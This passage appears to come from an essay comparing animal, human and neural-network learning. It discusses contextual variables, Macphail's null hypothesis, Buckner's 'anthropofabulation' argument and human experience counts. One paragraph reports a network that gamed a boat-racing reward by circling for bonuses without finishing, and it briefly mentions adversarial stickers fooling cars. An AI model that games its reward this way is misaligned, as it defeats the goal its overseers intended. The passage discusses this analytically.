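One experiment varied how many times pigeons had to peck the sample picture before the choices appeared. Those that pecked once or not at all failed with new pictures, while those that pecked 10 or 20 times did well. A later group pecked 20 times and still failed, because they had trained with only two pictures instead of three. Two pictures can appear in four arrangements, so a bird can memorise the right response to each. Three pictures allow 12, which makes learning the general rule more worthwhile. Pigeons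 that both pecked more and trained with three pictures did as well as monkeys.

Someone who varied only the number of pecks, always using two pictures, would probably have concluded that pecking made no difference. Varying one factor at a time can therefore miss an ability that appears only under the right combination of conditions. Colombo and Scarf conclude that the main difference in intelligence between species is how far researchers have to adjust for contextual variables. In a study of brittleness, the conditions a pigeon needed are also part of the result, because an ability that appears only with 20 pecks and three pictures is more brittle than one that appears with one touch and two pictures.

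In the 1980s, Euan Macphail used contextual variables to defend the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence. If one species solved a problem and another didn't, the cause might always be a contextual variable that nobody had ruled out. He acknowledged that no complete list of these variables exists. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) reports that most published responses were negative, and that one called the hypothesis an epitaph for the field. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is more sympathetic, but grants that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove.

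One could defend a similar null hypothesis about people and neural networks, that they are equally good learners and every difference comes from experience or test conditions. This would be just as hard to disprove, so the lack of a disproof is poor evidence for it. Colombo and Scarf point out that some contextual variables are much more plausible explanations than others. Few researchers would blame a failure on a slight difference in picture size. Anyone who attributes a difference to experience should say which experience is missing and predict that supplying it will remove the difference.

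The pattern of successes and failures can also make an excuse less plausible. Bastos and Taylor argue that if contextual variables explained everything, species should differ more the more distantly related they are, because it gets harder to make a task suit both. Yet great apes, crows and parrots can work out where a reward has gone when someone moves it inside a closed container, while lemurs and ring doves fail. The lemurs succeeded when they could see the reward moving, so they apparently wanted it and could handle the general setup. *Arthropod Intelligence?* reports that non-human primates sort pictures faster when they need to attend to only one feature, but pigeons don't. That difference is harder to blame on general motivation or eyesight than if pigeons did worse at everything.

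Networks are often easier to vary systematically than animals. Researchers can change a network's training data, size or length of training and test every version. The virtual chicks still failed after several such changes, whereas adding a few examples to the prompt removed language models' apparent weakness with nested sentences. With people, researchers can vary practice, viewing time and instructions, and they can compare groups with different experience. They can't vary a whole childhood, so they can rule out particular explanations based on past experience but not all of them.

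### Is the human standard inflated?

Buckner argues that many comparisons go wrong because critics overestimate people. He calls this bias anthropofabulation, which combines the assumption that human performance is the standard with an exaggerated idea of how good that performance is. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all its games could easily encourage this bias, since it doesn't mean that most people can.

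Buckner responds to the complaint that networks need too much data by arguing that we undercount human experience. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes receives at least 6,000 images, at 10 to 12 a second, though we might count the session as one example. He thinks the total could reach tens of thousands if we include replay in memory. He also questions claims that people learn a new handwritten character from a single example, because they have already practised many other characters for years. He says we can't fairly criticise networks for needing more examples until we know how much experience prepared the people.

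This is the argument from unmatched experience again, and it has the same limit, which is that we don't always need an exact count. Buckner himself reports that the Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. To catch up, Lee would have had to replay each game 2,000 times in his head. Even at one minute per game, that would have taken 190 years of nonstop replay. Mental replay may reduce the gap, but it is hard to see how it could close it.

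Buckner also compares networks that exploit badly designed rewards with people who do the same. In a boat-racing game, a network learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one gave them a few points. A change of goal would reveal a difference between the two, even though they look equally foolish under the original reward. If we offered the players a prize for completing the story instead, they could presumably start at once, while the network would have needed more training. Many current models can follow a new instruction without retraining, so this difference applies to the kind of network Buckner discussed rather than to AI in general.

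Critics of neural networks can best reply to Buckner by accepting that they should examine people as strictly as machines. Doing so removes some bad evidence for a difference between the two, but it doesn't show that people and networks are alike, and Buckner doesn't claim they are. He deliberately leaves open whether networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, which is a large part of the worry about brittleness. He also grants that altered pictures remain a security threat even if people have similar weaknesses. If a sticker can make a car miss a stop sign, its developers have to fix the problem no matter how often human drivers miss signs too.
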